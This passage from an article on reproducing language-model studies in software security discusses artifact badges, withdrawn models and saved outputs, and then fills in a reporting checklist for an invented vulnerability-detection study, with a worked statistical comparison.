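Conferences have the most direct influence, because they can inspect the code and data before awarding a badge. ACM's "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge requires materials that are complete, documented and working. But about a year after the conferences, Angermeir and colleagues examined the artifacts in their sample that held this badge, and half no longer met the requirements. Four had missing parts, three didn't work, and one had inadequate instructions.

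Angermeir and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers overlooked these problems or whether they arose later. Most of the materials hadn't changed since 2024, but a package that worked then can stop working when a library it depends on changes. They recommend that conferences require researchers to publish their materials wherever possible, with a full list of the software they used. Such a requirement would address more of the failures they found than any rule specific to language models. A badge is evidence that someone looked at the materials, but it doesn't show that a package from 2024 will still run in 2026.

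### When the provider withdraws the model

Even a well-reported study can't be fully reproduced once its model has been retired. One of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran had tested most of its ideas on code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had since withdrawn. They could repeat only a comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had to guess which snapshot to use. The study had proposed a prompting method meant to improve code summaries. In the new runs, the method kept a slight advantage on Java but did worse than the ordinary prompt on Python and PHP. New runs can't show whether it would still have helped code-davinci-002.

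When a model is no longer available, researchers can still score its saved outputs with another parser or judge, correct a wrong label and recalculate the results, or run a new model on the same cases and compare the two flaw by flaw. But the saved outputs don't show how the old model would have responded to a different prompt, a longer piece of code or a newly discovered flaw.

The number of saved runs limits what readers can learn about run-to-run variation, since a flaw the model rarely found may look like one it could never find. Saved outputs also lack any reasoning the provider withheld, and readers have to trust that the outputs came from the model named in the paper.

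Publishing the output of each stage makes a multi-stage system easier to reproduce. If LLM4Vuln had published all of GPT-4.1's summaries, another team could have given them to the same open detection models and repeated that step without a substitute for GPT-4.1. The team would still have needed GPT-4.1, or human reviewers, to judge the new answers in the same way.

An open baseline helps others check a study's conclusion more than its exact numbers. Suppose retrieval raises the scores of a commercial model and an open one by similar amounts. If the commercial model is later withdrawn, others can still use the open one to test whether retrieval helps, but they can't remeasure the commercial model's gain. If retrieval helped only the commercial model, the open baseline can't confirm the claim.

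Publishing everything at once may be unsafe when agents scan live projects, because the agents' reports can describe flaws that developers haven't fixed. Researchers can publish the prompts, settings and counts first and hold back those reports until fixes are available.

### The list filled in for an invented study

The details in the table come from a made-up study of whether three retrieved notes about past vulnerabilities help a model tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. The study tests a commercial model, H, and an open model, O, on 200 pairs, with and without the notes.

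| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | H, snapshot of September 14, 2026, through the provider's programming interface, October 5 to 9, 2026; O, 32 billion parameters, commit 4f2a91c |
| Quantization and software | H: not disclosed by provider; O: 8-bit, with the serving software and all libraries in a saved container |
| Settings | H: temperature not adjustable, medium reasoning effort; O: temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seeds 1 to 5; both: at most 8,000 output tokens |
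| Prompts | Four paraphrases, each tried once on 40 pairs from other projects with both models; the one with the best average used for both; all four published with their scores |
| Runs | Five per model and condition, 8,000 answers in all; every answer and verdict saved |
| Test set and input | 200 pairs from 61 CVEs, all published after both training cutoffs; median function 900 tokens; 6 of 400 prompts with notes cut at 16,000 tokens, losing part of the notes but none of the code |
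| Retrieval | 2,400 notes on CVEs published before 2025; copy of the collection, name of the embedding model, and the three notes for each function in order |
| Scoring | Program reads the last line, "VULNERABLE" or "SAFE"; 40 unreadable answers counted as wrong; no judge, since explanations not scored |
| Tools | None, and no web access |
| Cost | H: $83, including $6 for choosing the prompt; O: 11 hours on one GPU |
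| Result for H | Pairwise accuracy 0.31 without notes and 0.36 with them; standard deviation between runs 0.01 |

Suppose a second team runs model H three times with the notes and gets an average of 0.32. The gap between the two teams' averages is 0.04, and its standard error is 0.01 × √(1/5 + 1/3), or about 0.007, so the gap is very unlikely to be run-to-run variation.

Because the first team saved its retrieved notes, the second team can compare them with its own. It might find that 52 of the 400 functions received different notes and that nearly all the changed verdicts were on those functions. The search would then be the likely cause, perhaps because a newer version of the embedding software ranked the notes differently. The second team could check this by rerunning the model with the original notes in the prompts. If the score returned to about 0.36, the search caused the difference.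 If it stayed at 0.32, the team would next compare the answers and the program that read them.
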